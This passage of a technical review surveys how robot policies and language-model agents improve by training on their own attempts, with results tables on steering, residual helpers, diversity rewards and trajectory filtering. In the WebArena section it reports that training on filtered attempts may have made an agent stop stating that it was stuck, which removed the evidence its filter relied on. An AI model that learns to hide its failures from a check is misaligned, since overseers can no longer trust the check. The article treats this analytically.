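| Square | 30 | 56.3% | 58.4% | 64.9% | 71.4% |
| Transport | 10 | 46.6% | 51.4% | 59.2% | 68.2% |

Steering did little to improve the attempt in progress, but it made the recordings considerably more useful for training. Plain copying also helped here, by about as much as the first batch of successes did in Mirchandani and colleagues' experiments.

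Each percentage comes from 2,500 attempts by a single trained policy, so it measures that policy precisely but does not show how much results vary between training runs. That variation seems to be large. In a second round on Transport, 25 guided recordings in total gave 57%, while 15 gave 66% and 40 gave 67%. The best evidence for guidance is therefore how consistently it helped. Lin and colleagues compared guided and unguided recordings at three dataset sizes on each task, and the guided ones did better in all nine comparisons, by about seven points on average.

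A second round of fine-tuning improved the best result on all four tasks the researchers tried. On Tool Hang, two rounds raised the cloned policy's success rate from 3% to 24%. The later gains needed more recordings, perhaps because the dynamics model had been trained only on the first policy's attempts and fit later policies less well. The balance between old and new data mattered less. On the can task, success stayed between 56% and 60% as the share of guided recordings in each batch rose from 60% to 100%.

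Recordings of an easier task can also provide better training data. Taking a roll of tape off a hook is easier than hanging it up, and a recording of the removal played backwards looks roughly like the hanging. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) trains policies on such reversed recordings and uses the easy task to reset the scene between attempts. Over four rounds of supervised training, average success on four real-robot tasks rose from 40% to 70%.

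### A helper that corrects the policy

Steering toward the demonstrations cannot find a solution far from them. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a small helper network for each task with residual reinforcement learning, a method that brought no measurable gain in the chess study. The helper corrects the movements of a large frozen policy, usually π0 (the predecessor of π0.5), and is rewarded only for success. In simulation, the helpers reached at least 95% success on each of more than 120 tasks.

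To collect data, the researchers let the large policy act alone for a random number of steps and then bring in the helper. The recordings therefore include recoveries from the awkward positions this policy gets into. They then train the large policy on the successful recordings with ordinary behaviour cloning, after which it no longer needs the helper.

The researchers compared equal amounts of data from three sources on a benchmark of 90 simulated tasks: recordings made with the helper, human demonstrations, and the large policy's own successes. In some runs the data covered only a tenth of the tasks, so that the remaining tasks could test generalisation.

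| Source of training data | All tasks covered | Tenth of tasks covered: those tasks | Tenth of tasks covered: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with helper | 87.1% | 94.1% | 24.4% |
| People | 81.5% | 79.6% | 21.4% |
| Policy alone | 48.8% | 52.3% | 5.6% |

The helper's recordings did slightly better than human demonstrations and far better than the policy's own successes. The last row may make plain copying look weaker than it is. When the policy's own data covered 30% of the tasks, the policy scored only 20% on them, worse than with either less or more coverage, which suggests that something besides the quality of the recordings went wrong in training. Human demonstrations still prepared the policy better for long tasks made up of several shorter ones.

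A helper can also stay in place permanently. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a real robot practises eight tasks that form reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, so that finishing one sets up another. A vision-language model identifies which tasks are possible in the current scene, and the system favours those the robot has recently failed. The same model assesses success from photographs taken before and after each attempt. A helper network learns from 400 demonstrations and all of the robot's attempts, including failures. The system applies the helper's corrections only when a value function predicts that they will help.

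Over five runs, average success as judged by human assessors rose from 55% to 71.9%. Removing either the choice of weak tasks or the check on corrections made the improvement much smaller. The chosen judge agreed with human labels on all 100 test pairs, and four alternatives agreed on 95 to 98. These results are far better than the scores in *FailBench*, probably because it is easy to see whether a drawer is open or a mug is on its stand.

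### An AI agent as the collector

*Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* uses Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model, as its agent. The agent looks at the scene, plans the task and moves the arm close to an object. It then hands control to a learned policy for the contact, checks the result and tries again if necessary. In randomised simulated scenes, this combination succeeds 98.4% of the time.

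Despite that figure, its recordings contain retries and fussy adjustments of the arm. A language model therefore marks the useful parts of each recording, and the agent repeats the task from the beginning, following only those parts. The new recording enters the training set if the task succeeds, the steps occur in the right order and no grasp misses its object. A cheaper model made most of the recordings, and two rounds of collection cost about $1,013 in model fees, or around 42 cents for each of the 2,400 recordings.

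The near-tie reported in the previous section held in harder scenes with new textures, objects and lighting, where the policy trained on the agent's data scored 54.2% and the one trained on expert demonstrations scored 55.6%. With twice as many recordings on 30 of the tasks, the agent's data did three points better than the expert data in the easier scenes and almost three points worse in the harder ones. The expert demonstrations probably came from a script rather than people, since the benchmark has a scripted expert that reads the exact state of the simulator. The comparison doesn't show how much the clean-up contributed, because both policies trained on tidy data.

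When the agent's own policy also trained on the recordings, it could take over much earlier in a task, which cut model fees per attempt by 41% and time by 37.5%. The success rate hardly changed because it was already high.

### Why better recordings help

In controlled comparisons in *ReGuide* and in the work of Xiao and colleagues, policies trained on recordings from the stronger collector performed better than those trained on the same number of successes from a weaker one. More data alone therefore doesn't explain why these methods succeed.

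Data from two collectors that both always succeed can still train policies with very different success rates. In a cube-picking task on a real robot, Xiao and colleagues trained π0 on 200 human demonstrations, then added data from one of three sources: their own reinforcement-learning method, another reinforcement-learning policy, or human demonstrations. Both reinforcement-learning policies succeeded every time. The final policy picked up the cube in 30 of 30 attempts with data from their own method, 16 with data from the other reinforcement-learning policy, and 10 with human demonstrations.

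The weaker policies often pushed the cube into a corner, where the gripper got stuck. Neither the people nor the other reinforcement-learning policy had been in that corner, so their recordings did not show how to get out. The helper had started from wherever π0 left it, and its recordings included the escape. A simulated test supports this explanation. As the researchers let the large policy act for longer before the helper took over, performance first improved and then declined.

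The helper thus did the job of the human expert in DAgger, which neither plain copying nor ordinary demonstrations can do.

Xiao and colleagues hypothesise that a policy also forgets less when it trains on recordings close to its existing behaviour. The reasons for the LanguageTable gains are even less certain, because Ghasemipour and colleagues did not train a comparison policy on only the successful attempts. A reward for every step gives the policy more information than one success-or-failure label per attempt, which may well explain much of the improvement. Yet the chess study also scored individual moments with a learned value function, and its policies gained almost nothing. One difference is that the chess policies learned from a single batch of old attempts, while the LanguageTable robots collected new ones after every few updates.

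### What a self-generated success costs

A method can beat plain copying and still be a poor use of people's time. If an attempt takes t minutes, one person supervises n robots, and the policy succeeds with probability p, then each self-generated success costs

t / (n × p)

minutes of human time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attempt takes one minute, one person supervises four robots, and half the attempts succeed. A success then costs 0.5 human minutes. If a demonstration takes 1.5 minutes, practice pays only when a self-generated success is worth more than a third of a demonstration. The table keeps the same illustrative times and varies the other two inputs.

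| Robots per supervisor | Success rate | Human minutes per success | Break-even value, in demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 20% | 5 | 3.33 |

Setting up the judge and the resets takes extra time. Two hours of preparation, spread over 320 successes, would raise the break-even value in the first row from 0.33 to 0.58.

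For the tape robot, practice was plainly a worse choice than more demonstrations. At the rates in the first row, its 320 successes would have taken 160 human minutes and added two percentage points, while 30 more demonstrations would have taken 45 minutes and added 36. In the chess study, a success seemed to be worth about as much as a demonstration, so practice would have been the better choice with four robots per supervisor but not with one.

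On the cube task, the helper's data produced a much better policy than human demonstrations, and collecting it would have taken about as much of a person's time even if someone had watched the robot throughout. Another 200 demonstrations would take five hours at 1.5 minutes each. The helper needed up to two hours of training, and 200 successes at a minute each would take a little over three hours more. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) also found that attempts selected by an automatic verifier could match an equal number of human demonstrations on real robots. However, it tested each policy only 20 times, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 points.

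The formula fits less well when a method also learns from failures, as on LanguageTable. The relevant figure there was about 20 hours of one person's time. Spending another 20 hours on demonstrations would probably have added little, because quadrupling the demonstrations had barely changed the success rate.

The amount of human time a run takes depends on whether the supervisor can do other work during it. In one six-hour run, Fang and colleagues' robot made 456 attempts and needed help 30 times, usually because it had dropped an object in an awkward position. The run took six hours of human time if someone had to stand by, but only half an hour if that person could work elsewhere and spend a minute on each rescue. The robot never went more than 48 minutes without help, so it could not have run unattended overnight. *REVOLVE* (2026) reports a similar saving from automatic monitoring, which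 cut the human time for 400 test attempts from 2.67 hours to 0.13.

Computing also costs money, though often not much. *SUN* (2026) trains a controller for each task to generate demonstrations. At $7.25 an hour for a human operator and $0.51 an hour for a graphics processor, the generated demonstrations became as cheap as human ones after 16 to 57 successes, depending on the task. Most of the initial cost came from training the controller, which averaged $6.95. This calculation assumes that a generated demonstration is as valuable as a human one, which was true of some collectors described here but far from true of the tape robot.

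## Robot experiments: narrowing, forgetting and their remedies

Narrowing and forgetting can both go unnoticed while the success rate on the practised task rises. Some experiments measure these losses directly and test ways to prevent them.

### Counting the ways a robot does a task

In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) used simulated tasks with several solutions each. In Reach, an arm touches a ball after passing an obstacle on the left or the right. In Lift, it stands a peg upright from either of two sides. Avoid has 24 routes between obstacles. A four-legged robot can walk to any of four goals, and a kitchen robot must finish any three of four chores, which allows 24 possible sequences. A hand-written rule assigns each attempt to one of these solutions, and a solution counts as mastered if at least 80% of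 the attempts that use it succeed.

Programs rather than people supplied the demonstrations for the first four tasks. The researchers cloned a policy from the demonstrations, then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning, using rewards from the simulator and without reusing the demonstrations. They compared three kinds of fine-tuning. Direct fine-tuning changes the cloned network itself. Residual learning freezes that network and adds a helper that corrects its output, as in the chess study. Steering also freezes the cloned network, but trains a second network to choose the random numbers that the first turns into movements.

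The table shows the results for steering, averaged over three training runs, with and without a reward for diversity.

| Task (number of ways) | Success of cloned policy | Success after steering | Ways mastered | Success with diversity reward | Ways mastered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (2) | 32% | 98% | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| Lift (2) | 14% | 78% | 0.7 | 88% | 1.7 |
| Avoid (24) | 94% | 100% | 2 | 100% | 10 |
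| Walking (4) | 41% | 100% | 1 | 97% | 3.7 |
| Kitchen (24) | 0% | 99% | 1 | 82% | 2.3 |

The loss is clearest on Avoid, where the cloned policy had learned 20 routes. Fine-tuning raised its success rate by six points but reduced the number of routes to two. The researchers suspect that most of the training went to shorter routes because they yield rewards sooner.

The other two kinds of fine-tuning narrowed behaviour too, though not on the same tasks. On Lift, both reached at least 99% success and almost always used the same side of the peg. Residual learning kept nearly all four goals in the walking task but only one route on Avoid.

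Behaviour also narrowed more when the practice task was further from the demonstrations. In a simple navigation test with four goals, the researchers rotated the goals around the starting point by 22.5 or 45 degrees before fine-tuning. Direct fine-tuning reached 100% success at both angles, but it kept an average of only 2.3 of the four goals after the smaller rotation and 1.7 after the larger one.

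### A reward for distinct behaviour

The diversity reward needs no list of the ways to do a task. At the start of each attempt, the system draws a code z, such as a number from 1 to 4, and gives it to the steering network for the whole attempt. A classifier sees the situations the robot reaches and tries to guess the code. The reward at each step is

r = task reward + λ [ln q(z|s) − ln p(z)],

where q(z|s) is the probability that the classifier gives to the true code in situation s, p(z) is the probability of drawing that code, and λ sets the weight of diversity. With four equally likely codes, the bracket is worth 1.28 if the classifier is 90% sure of the right one, zero if it is only guessing, and −1.61 if it gives the right one 5%. The robot therefore earns most when each code leads to recognisably different behaviour. For the first 200 training cycles it earns only this part of the reward,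 so that it can find its different behaviours before the task reward starts to favour one of them.

Longhini and colleagues checked the measure on policies cloned from demonstrations with one, two and four goals. The bracket averaged 0.00, 0.58 and 1.06 respectively, compared with the 0, 0.69 and 1.39 that perfect recognition would have given.

On Lift, residual learning with this reward used both sides of the peg, with 99% success. Direct fine-tuning with the same reward still used only one side. In the walking task, two more general bonuses, for random actions and for unfamiliar situations, also left the robot with a single goal. These bonuses encourage a robot to vary its behaviour but do not require it to keep several complete solutions.

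The drop in success ranged from zero on Avoid to 17 points in the kitchen, where some orders of the chores were harder than others. A larger λ lowered success further. The classifier can also reward differences that don't matter, because two codes may lead to the same goal by slightly different paths. In the navigation test, four codes recovered only three of the four goals, while eight codes combined with residual learning recovered all four.

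### Cloning after the demonstrations are gone

Narrowing can also stop an agent from learning, because a policy that tries fewer actions collects less informative data. *Freeze, Don't Clone* examined this in 35 simulated manipulation and walking tasks. Each agent trained on a fixed dataset for a million updates, then practised without the dataset for a million steps, with rewards from the simulator.

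In one of the designs, a network trained by behaviour cloning proposes 32 or 64 actions, and a value function selects the one it rates highest. Methods of this kind usually continue behaviour cloning during practice, which keeps the network close to the demonstrations as long as those remain in the data. Once they are gone, the network learns to copy the agent's own recent actions, including those from failed attempts, which filtered behaviour cloning would at least have removed. If the value function is inaccurate at first, the network soon proposes only the actions that the value function wrongly rated highest.

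The remedy was to freeze the cloned network and keep training only the value function and other decision-making parts. The next table gives final success rates for a second design, in which a separate fast network acts and is trained to stay close to the cloned one.

| Task | Cloning continues | Cloned network frozen | Frozen, but the acting network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging two cubes | 0% | 98% | 0% |
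| Four-legged robot dribbling a ball | 0% | 30% | 0% |

The 30% varied widely between training runs. The last column shows that a frozen network helps only if the agent still uses it.

Several other explanations for the collapse failed when the researchers tested them. Making the cloning term ten times weaker or stronger did not prevent it, and neither did resetting the optimiser's running averages. Filling the new dataset with 25,000 steps of the pretrained policy's behaviour prevented complete failure, but freezing still gave much better results. Agents also did better the sooner they stopped cloning. In a separate series on the same two tasks, those that stopped immediately finished at 85% and 71%, those that stopped after 200,000 steps at 71% and 49%, and those that never stopped at 40% and 19%.

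Measurements during training fit the proposed cause. Within the first 100,000 steps, the cloned network became much worse at predicting the actions in the deleted data. It also proposed fewer different actions in each situation, and the agent moved around less. The value function then became worse at distinguishing the situations and actions in good attempts from those in bad ones.

The same collapse occurred with human data. On two tasks from the Robomimic benchmark, each with 300 demonstrations from six operators of varying skill, continued cloning severely degraded the policy, and freezing the policy prevented this. Freezing requires a network that can represent several different actions for the same situation. With a network that could represent only a single typical action and some spread around it, performance collapsed even without further cloning.

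### One policy shows too little

A cloned policy can have a narrow range of actions even before it practises. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, sampled actions from one cloned policy and from three policies trained separately on the same data. The pooled actions of the three policies spread much more widely than those of the single policy, which clustered tightly.

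This matters because a value function can only compare actions that appear in its training data. Suppose the tape robot always closes its gripper within a millimetre of the roll's centre and succeeds half the time. From its recordings, a value function can learn that the situation leads to success 50% of the time, but not whether gripping five millimetres to the left would raise that to 80%. It therefore gives every action in that situation nearly the same rating. When Dong and colleagues trained a value function on one policy's attempts, its ratings hardly varied between actions.

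Their remedy is to train several extra policies on the same demonstrations and have each make some of the attempts used to begin training the value function. The policies start from different random weights, so they tend to settle on somewhat different actions. The researchers tested this on six simulated manipulation tasks, three of them with human demonstrations. The simulator supplied the rewards, and half of each training batch came from the original data. Pooling the policies' attempts improved performance by an average of 26% over pretraining the value function in the usual way. With the total number of attempts fixed, more policies generally gave better results, and five extra policies gave the best.

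Those results measure success and learning speed. The variety was in the training data, and the results do not show whether the final policy kept more ways of doing the task. Training five extra policies takes little compute with 10 to 100 demonstrations and small networks, but would take far more with a large pretrained model.

### Keeping some of the old data

The most common protection against forgetting is to mix old recordings into the new training data. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on robot models that learned ten simulated tasks one after another, using only behaviour cloning on demonstrations. The paper measured forgetting as the average fall in a task's success rate after the model had trained on later tasks.

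On one set of tasks, training π0 on each new task alone lowered its performance on earlier tasks by 70 points. Penalising changes to the weights most important to earlier tasks reduced the drop only to 61 points, while keeping about 20% of each earlier task's data eliminated it. With only 2% kept, pretrained models lost 10 to 20 points on average, and smaller policies trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. The pretrained models also regained forgotten skills after a few more training steps on the old task, so they had retained some of what those skills required.

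Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, cite that result to justify keeping 10% of the original data while a robot model trains on its own successes. Their method, Q-DEG, searches for simulated scenes in which the model usually fails but sometimes succeeds. It varies the objects' positions, the camera, the lighting and the colours, and favours scenes that the model represents differently. The simulator judges four attempts in each scene. The model then trains by behaviour cloning on the shortest success from each scene and the retained data.

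For comparison, the researchers also trained models on successes from scenes chosen only for their difficulty and from the original scenes with small random changes. The table gives success rates on the ten original tasks across 500 attempts.

| Model | Before | After Q-DEG | After difficult scenes | After random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% | 89.6% | 82.6% | 68.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 93.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
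| π0.5 | 98.4% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 85.6% |

Every version did worse on the original tasks, although the drop of 2.4 points for OpenVLA-OFT after Q-DEG could be due to chance. But Q-DEG raised the average across the original tasks and three sets of altered scenes by 4 to 18 points. Forgetting was usually worse when the practice scenes were less varied, so a 10% share of old data did not make up for narrow new data. Zhao and colleagues report no run without the old data, so how much it helped is unknown.

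Q-DEG also narrows behaviour by design, keeping only one success per scene because conflicting examples of what to do in the same situation make imitation harder. The variety in its data comes from the scenes, and nobody counted how many ways of doing each task the models retained.

### Generating the instruction instead of the actions

A model can also practise without copying its own movements. *Data-Centric Recursive Self-Improvement for Navigation via Policy-Synchronized Language-Action Dual Bootstrapping* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes RSI-Nav, which trains a model to follow written directions through simulated buildings. The system starts with many recorded routes that have no directions. The model writes directions for a route, returns to the start and tries to follow them. A program accepts the directions if the model stops within three metres of the route's end and has not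 wandered too far on the way.

The system then trains on the accepted directions together with the original route, and discards the path the model actually took. Li and colleagues explain that copying the model's own paths would let its errors accumulate from round to round, and that rendering new camera images for those paths would take a lot of computation. So if the model takes a needless detour but still arrives, supervised training does not teach it the detour.

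After each batch of 16,384 routes, the model trains on the accepted pairs and on retained spatial reasoning data. Over the full run, its success rate rose from 52.9% to 68.6% on one test of unfamiliar buildings and from 54.7% to 72.4% on another. Scores on four spatial reasoning tests rose slightly, so the model showed no forgetting there. No comparison run trained on the model's own paths, so the results do not show how much the original routes contributed.

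The directions can still drift. If the model names the wrong landmark but reaches the end anyway, the mistake enters training. Valid directions fail the test if the model cannot yet follow them, which may gradually shift the accepted data towards easier routes.

### How the remedies compare

These remedies act on different parts of the loop, and most of them address only one kind of loss.

| Remedy | What it protects | What researchers compared it with | Main limit |
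|---|---|---|---|
| Retaining demonstrations | Abilities that the kept data cover | No old data, a penalty on changing weights, freezing | Can also hold back improvement |
| Freezing the cloned network | The actions it can propose | Continued cloning, retained data, freezing plus a diversity reward | The agent may still use only one way |
| Rewarding diversity | Distinct complete solutions | The same training without it, general exploration bonuses | Lower success on some tasks |
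| Pooling several policies | Variety in the value function's data | One policy, with an equal number of attempts | More policies to train and run |
| Keeping original trajectories as the target | The actions that the policy copies | Nothing comparable | Needs a stock of good trajectories |

Only two pairs from this list have been compared directly. *Freeze, Don't Clone* compared freezing with retaining the full original dataset and continuing to clone. Freezing often performed nearly as well as retaining the data, and equally well on the human demonstrations. With a diffusion network, freezing did better on the cube task. On the ball-dribbling task, the same network's performance fell towards zero during continued cloning, even with all the old data available.

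Longhini and colleagues in effect compared freezing the cloned network alone with freezing it and adding a diversity reward. Steering and residual learning both leave that network unchanged, but without the reward each kept only one or two routes on the Avoid task. With the reward, steering kept ten routes and residual learning kept seven.

The two studies reach seemingly different conclusions about freezing because they measured different things. A frozen network can still propose many actions, which gives a value function alternatives to learn from, but the part of the agent that chooses among them can settle on the same one every time. Freezing therefore prevents the cloned network from forgetting but does not prevent narrow behaviour. It makes the narrowing easier to undo, because removing the steering network restores the original policy, along with its lower success rate.

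None of these experiments compares retaining demonstrations with rewarding diversity, and they compare pooling only with using a single policy. None restarts training from the pretrained model each round, as some large systems do.

### When one way is enough

Losing alternatives does no harm if the remaining way works and conditions stay the same. On Lift, residual learning without the diversity reward succeeded every time from one side of the peg. In the kitchen, the less varied policy was better at finishing chores. It always moved the kettle, turned on a burner and then switched on the light, and it finished three chores in 99% of attempts, compared with 82% for the more varied policy.

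The usual argument for keeping alternatives is that the robot may need them when something changes. Longhini and colleagues tested this by locking a joint in one of the walking robot's legs. The ordinary steering policy, trained under the same condition, still reached a goal 98% of the time, always the same one. The varied policy kept attempting all four goals and reached one only 69% of the time. It succeeded in 98%, 92% and 79% of its attempts at three of the goals, but in only 2% at the fourth. An operator who used only the codes for the best two goals could expect about 95%. Variety was therefore of little use here unless something selected the behaviour that suited the conditions. Alternatives should help most when the goal the ordinary policy always reached is blocked after training, but the test did not include that case.

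In other cases, the loss of variety matters even if the robot still succeeds at its task. A walking robot that always goes to the first goal is useless to someone who wants it at the third, however high its success rate. An agent that will keep learning also needs some variety in its actions, because its value function can't be trained to tell better actions from worse ones if the agent always does the same thing.

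## Language-model agents: gains from their own trajectories

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a search query, a command or the number of a link to click. Before it attempts any task, the model has trained on a vast amount of human writing, including instructions and computer code. Developers may then train it on recordings of the tasks, made by people or by another model. Unlike a robot policy trained from scratch, which can do nothing useful before its first demonstrations, a language model can often complete some tasks without any, so it can produce the first successful trajectories itself.

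Practice is also easier to organise. A developer can run many copies of a website and, unlike with a real robot, reset one to an earlier state to try a different action. A program can often judge the result too, by running tests on code or checking what the agent bought. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this doesn't work: a web form that appears to go through without showing whether each field was right.

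Many studies in this field use distillation, which trains an agent on recordings of a stronger model (the teacher) instead of on its own attempts. These studies can show which recordings are worth copying, but not whether the agent could have produced them itself.

### A web agent that filtered its own attempts

Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve at Web Agent Tasks*, ran an early test of self-training on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on six websites. Typical tasks are finding the driving time between two places and adding a product to a wish list. Their agent was Qwen-1.5-72B, an openly available chat model, which they did not train on demonstrations of these tasks. It attempted each task once. A filter then discarded every attempt in which the model called the task impossible, declined to answer, wrote an invalid command or ran into an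 error. The researchers used WebArena's own results checker only for measurement.

The filter kept 58 attempts, of which 43% had actually succeeded, compared with 7% of all attempts. Fine-tuning on steps from these attempts raised the number of tasks solved from 58 to 72, a relative gain of 24%. The researchers also had the model invent examples, including the task, the web page and the action to take, but nobody tried these out. Training on both kinds of data raised the number of tasks solved from 58 to 76 (7.14% to 9.36%), a relative gain of 31%. Training on the invented examples alone lowered it to 50.

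These numbers are small. An agent that immediately answers "not applicable" to every task solves 38 of them, because WebArena accepts that answer for those tasks. A difference of 18 tasks in 812 could also be due to chance if the two runs were independent. In addition, the researchers tested the model on the same tasks it had practised on, although it never saw the correct results. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but its second round clearly shows how a filter can fail.

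For that round, the agent that had trained only on its own attempts tried all the tasks again. The counts below are calculated from the rates Patel and colleagues report.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed the filter | 58 | 131 |
| Successes among them | 25 | 33 |
| Failures among them | 33 | 98 |
| Share of all failures that passed | 4% | 13% |
| Tasks solved after training | 72 | 68 |

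The second round produced more than twice as much data as the first, but nearly all the additional attempts were failures, and the agent solved four fewer tasks than it had after the first round. Some of the increase came from the researchers using the original model's attempt whenever the filter rejected the new one. But the original model could have contributed at most 33 of the 98 failures, so at least 65 came from the newer agent.

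The filter detected many failures from the model's own statements that it was stuck. Training only on attempts without such statements probably made the statements rarer, whether or not the agent got stuck less often. If so, the training removed the evidence the filter relied on. An outside check of the website's final state would not have had this weakness.

### Successes as examples in the prompt

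An agent can also use its past successes without any training. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, store the agent's successful trajectories in a database, and for each new task the system copies stored trajectories into the prompt as worked examples. The three benchmarks they used check success automatically, so nobody has to label the attempts.

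Simply accumulating successful trajectories raised the success rate on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, from 73% to 89%. The rate rose from 55% to 64% on the puzzle game Wordcraft and from 75% to 79% on a test of database queries. These gains were larger than those from replacing the model, GPT-4o mini, with the more capable GPT-4o, and about as large as those from letting the agent try each task several times.

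Two further steps raised the ALFWorld success rate to 93%. The system maintained several databases of trajectories and copied the contents of the best-performing ones to others. It also chose which individual trajectories to keep by how much they helped when included in a prompt. All the stored trajectories were successes, so the extra gain came from selecting among successes by their effect on later attempts, which filtered behaviour cloning does not do.

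When trajectories are stored as prompt examples, a developer can delete a harmful one and end its direct effect at once, whereas a habit learned through training may need retraining to remove. Prompt examples also leave the model's weights unchanged, so it can't forget how to do other tasks. However, each example lengthens the prompt and increases the compute needed for every later step, and only a few long trajectories fit. Training can draw on thousands of trajectories without increasing the compute needed to run the agent. Both methods create feedback between rounds, because earlier successes influence which attempts the agent makes next.

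### Learning what other actions would have done

An agent can observe the effects of its actions even when no program can judge whether it succeeded. Zhang and colleagues start with expert trajectories. In each situation the expert faced, they have the agent try several actions the expert did not take and record what follows each one. They then compare two ways of learning from these results without scoring them.

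Implicit world modelling trains the agent to predict what an action will lead to. In one ALFWorld example, the agent must put two books in a bed and is standing at a desk with three books on it. The expert picks up a book. The added data show that examining the desk changes nothing, and that checking the inventory reveals that the agent is carrying nothing. If s is the situation, a the action and s′ what follows, this stage of training raises

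log p(s′ | s, a)

for the expert's actions and the alternatives alike. The same network then learns to choose actions by ordinary behaviour cloning on the expert data.

Self-reflection makes the comparison explicit. The model sees the expert's action, the alternatives and the result of each, and writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better. Suppose a shopper wants a shirt for under $20, and the expert clicks on a blue one for $15. The agent tries a red one for $30, and the explanation points out that it exceeds the budget. If c is the explanation and a* is the expert's action, training raises

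log p(c, a* | s),

so the agent learns to reason its way to the expert's choice. The researchers mix these examples with the original demonstrations.

Neither method teaches the agent to imitate its own actions, so it does not learn to copy its mistakes, as in RSI-Nav. However, the expert has to be right. In self-reflection, the model is prompted to justify the expert's action, and it would presumably produce a plausible justification for a bad one too. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, some of the human choices were poor, so the researchers wrote explanations only for trajectories that could finish the task in fewer than 15 steps. Self-reflection also worked best with two to four alternatives per situation. With many more, some were as good as the expert's action, which weakened the contrast.

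The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of three models tested in all eight environments. Scores are success rates, except on SearchQA, where they measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

| Environment | Source of expert trajectories | Behaviour cloning | With world modelling | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Optimal solutions supplied with the benchmark | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
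| ScienceWorld (experiments) | Optimal solutions supplied with the benchmark | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | Made with a language model | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | Made with a language model | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | Made with a language model | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (web questions) | Made with a language model | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
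| WebShop (shopping) | People | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | People or models | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat behaviour cloning for every model in every environment, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. World modelling helped most in the shopping environment, where pages respond predictably. Self-reflection helped most in itinerary planning, where the agent must satisfy many constraints at once.

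The study also measured how many demonstrations this practice could replace. On WebShop, an agent trained with either method on one eighth of the 1,571 human trajectories did better than an agent cloned from all of them. On ALFWorld, half of the demonstrations were enough. Collecting more demonstrations for WebShop would therefore have been a worse use of human time, provided that a simulator already existed in which the agent could try any action safely. On a real shopping site, some of those actions would place orders.

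Some of the practice used random actions rather than ones chosen by the agent's own policy. For world modelling on ALFWorld, the researchers drew eight alternatives at random from the allowed actions at each of 21,031 expert steps, which gave 189,279 examples with the expert's actions included. The improvement there came from learning how the environment responds.

A further comparison shows that the observed results matter more than the additional text. Training on explanations of the expert's actions that the model wrote without seeing what the alternatives led to lowered success on WebShop from 47.3% to 25.0%. The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another, using the expert's action as the better response and the agent's as the worse. Training collapsed within a few dozen updates, and the best version saved before then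 reached 53.1%.

The researchers then added reinforcement learning in three environments where a program could reward success. On ALFWorld, this raised the cloned 8B model's success rate from 80.5% to 93.8% and the self-reflection model's from 85.2% to 98.5%. Without any demonstrations, the same reinforcement learning raised the original model's rate from 25.0% to 83.6%. The self-reflection model, which had started with expert trajectories and explored around them, therefore finished about 15 points ahead of the model trained by reinforcement learning alone.

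### Regenerating the teacher's trajectories

*AREX* (2026) describes a research agent from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that answers difficult questions by searching the web over many steps. Stronger teacher models produced its original trajectories, and the developers removed those in which a teacher guessed an answer, ignored what a page contained or drew conclusions without evidence.

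In a preliminary experiment, an intermediate agent that had already learned to browse reattempted the problems from the original trajectories. The developers trained a fresh copy of the original 122-billion-parameter model on the attempts they accepted. It scored 57.1% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, compared with 52.3% for a copy trained on the original trajectories. Both copies started from the same weights and used the same problems and training settings, so the difference has to come from the trajectories and not from additional training of one model.

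Surprisingly, the student's own trajectories were better training data than its teacher's. The developers suggest that the regenerated trajectories may be closer to what the model would do anyway, make more consistent decisions about what to search for, or contain tidier reasoning. Keeping only accepted attempts may also have helped, as it does in any filtered behaviour cloning. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

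The developers used a simplified agent with fewer tools and without several parts of the final training method, and they did not test whether the gain holds with those parts restored. They also warn that regenerated trajectories may inherit or amplify the intermediate agent's biases. The finished AREX system, which scored 82.5%, does not use the technique. They ran only one round, so the result does not show whether a third generation of trajectories would be better or worse than the second.

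### Filtering by outcome and by behaviour

A filter can select attempts by their outcome, by the agent's behaviour along the way, or by both. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared these options directly in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*. Each agent in their study receives a small language model, a graphics processor and a time limit. It must find data, train the model and submit a version that scores better on a given benchmark.

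Frontier models produced all the trajectories, so this is distillation, not self-training. The behaviour filter removed trajectories with known bad patterns, such as repeatedly changing the training recipe without checking the model's errors. The outcome filter removed trajectories whose submitted model showed no measurable improvement. The researchers then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, on the trajectories each filter left.

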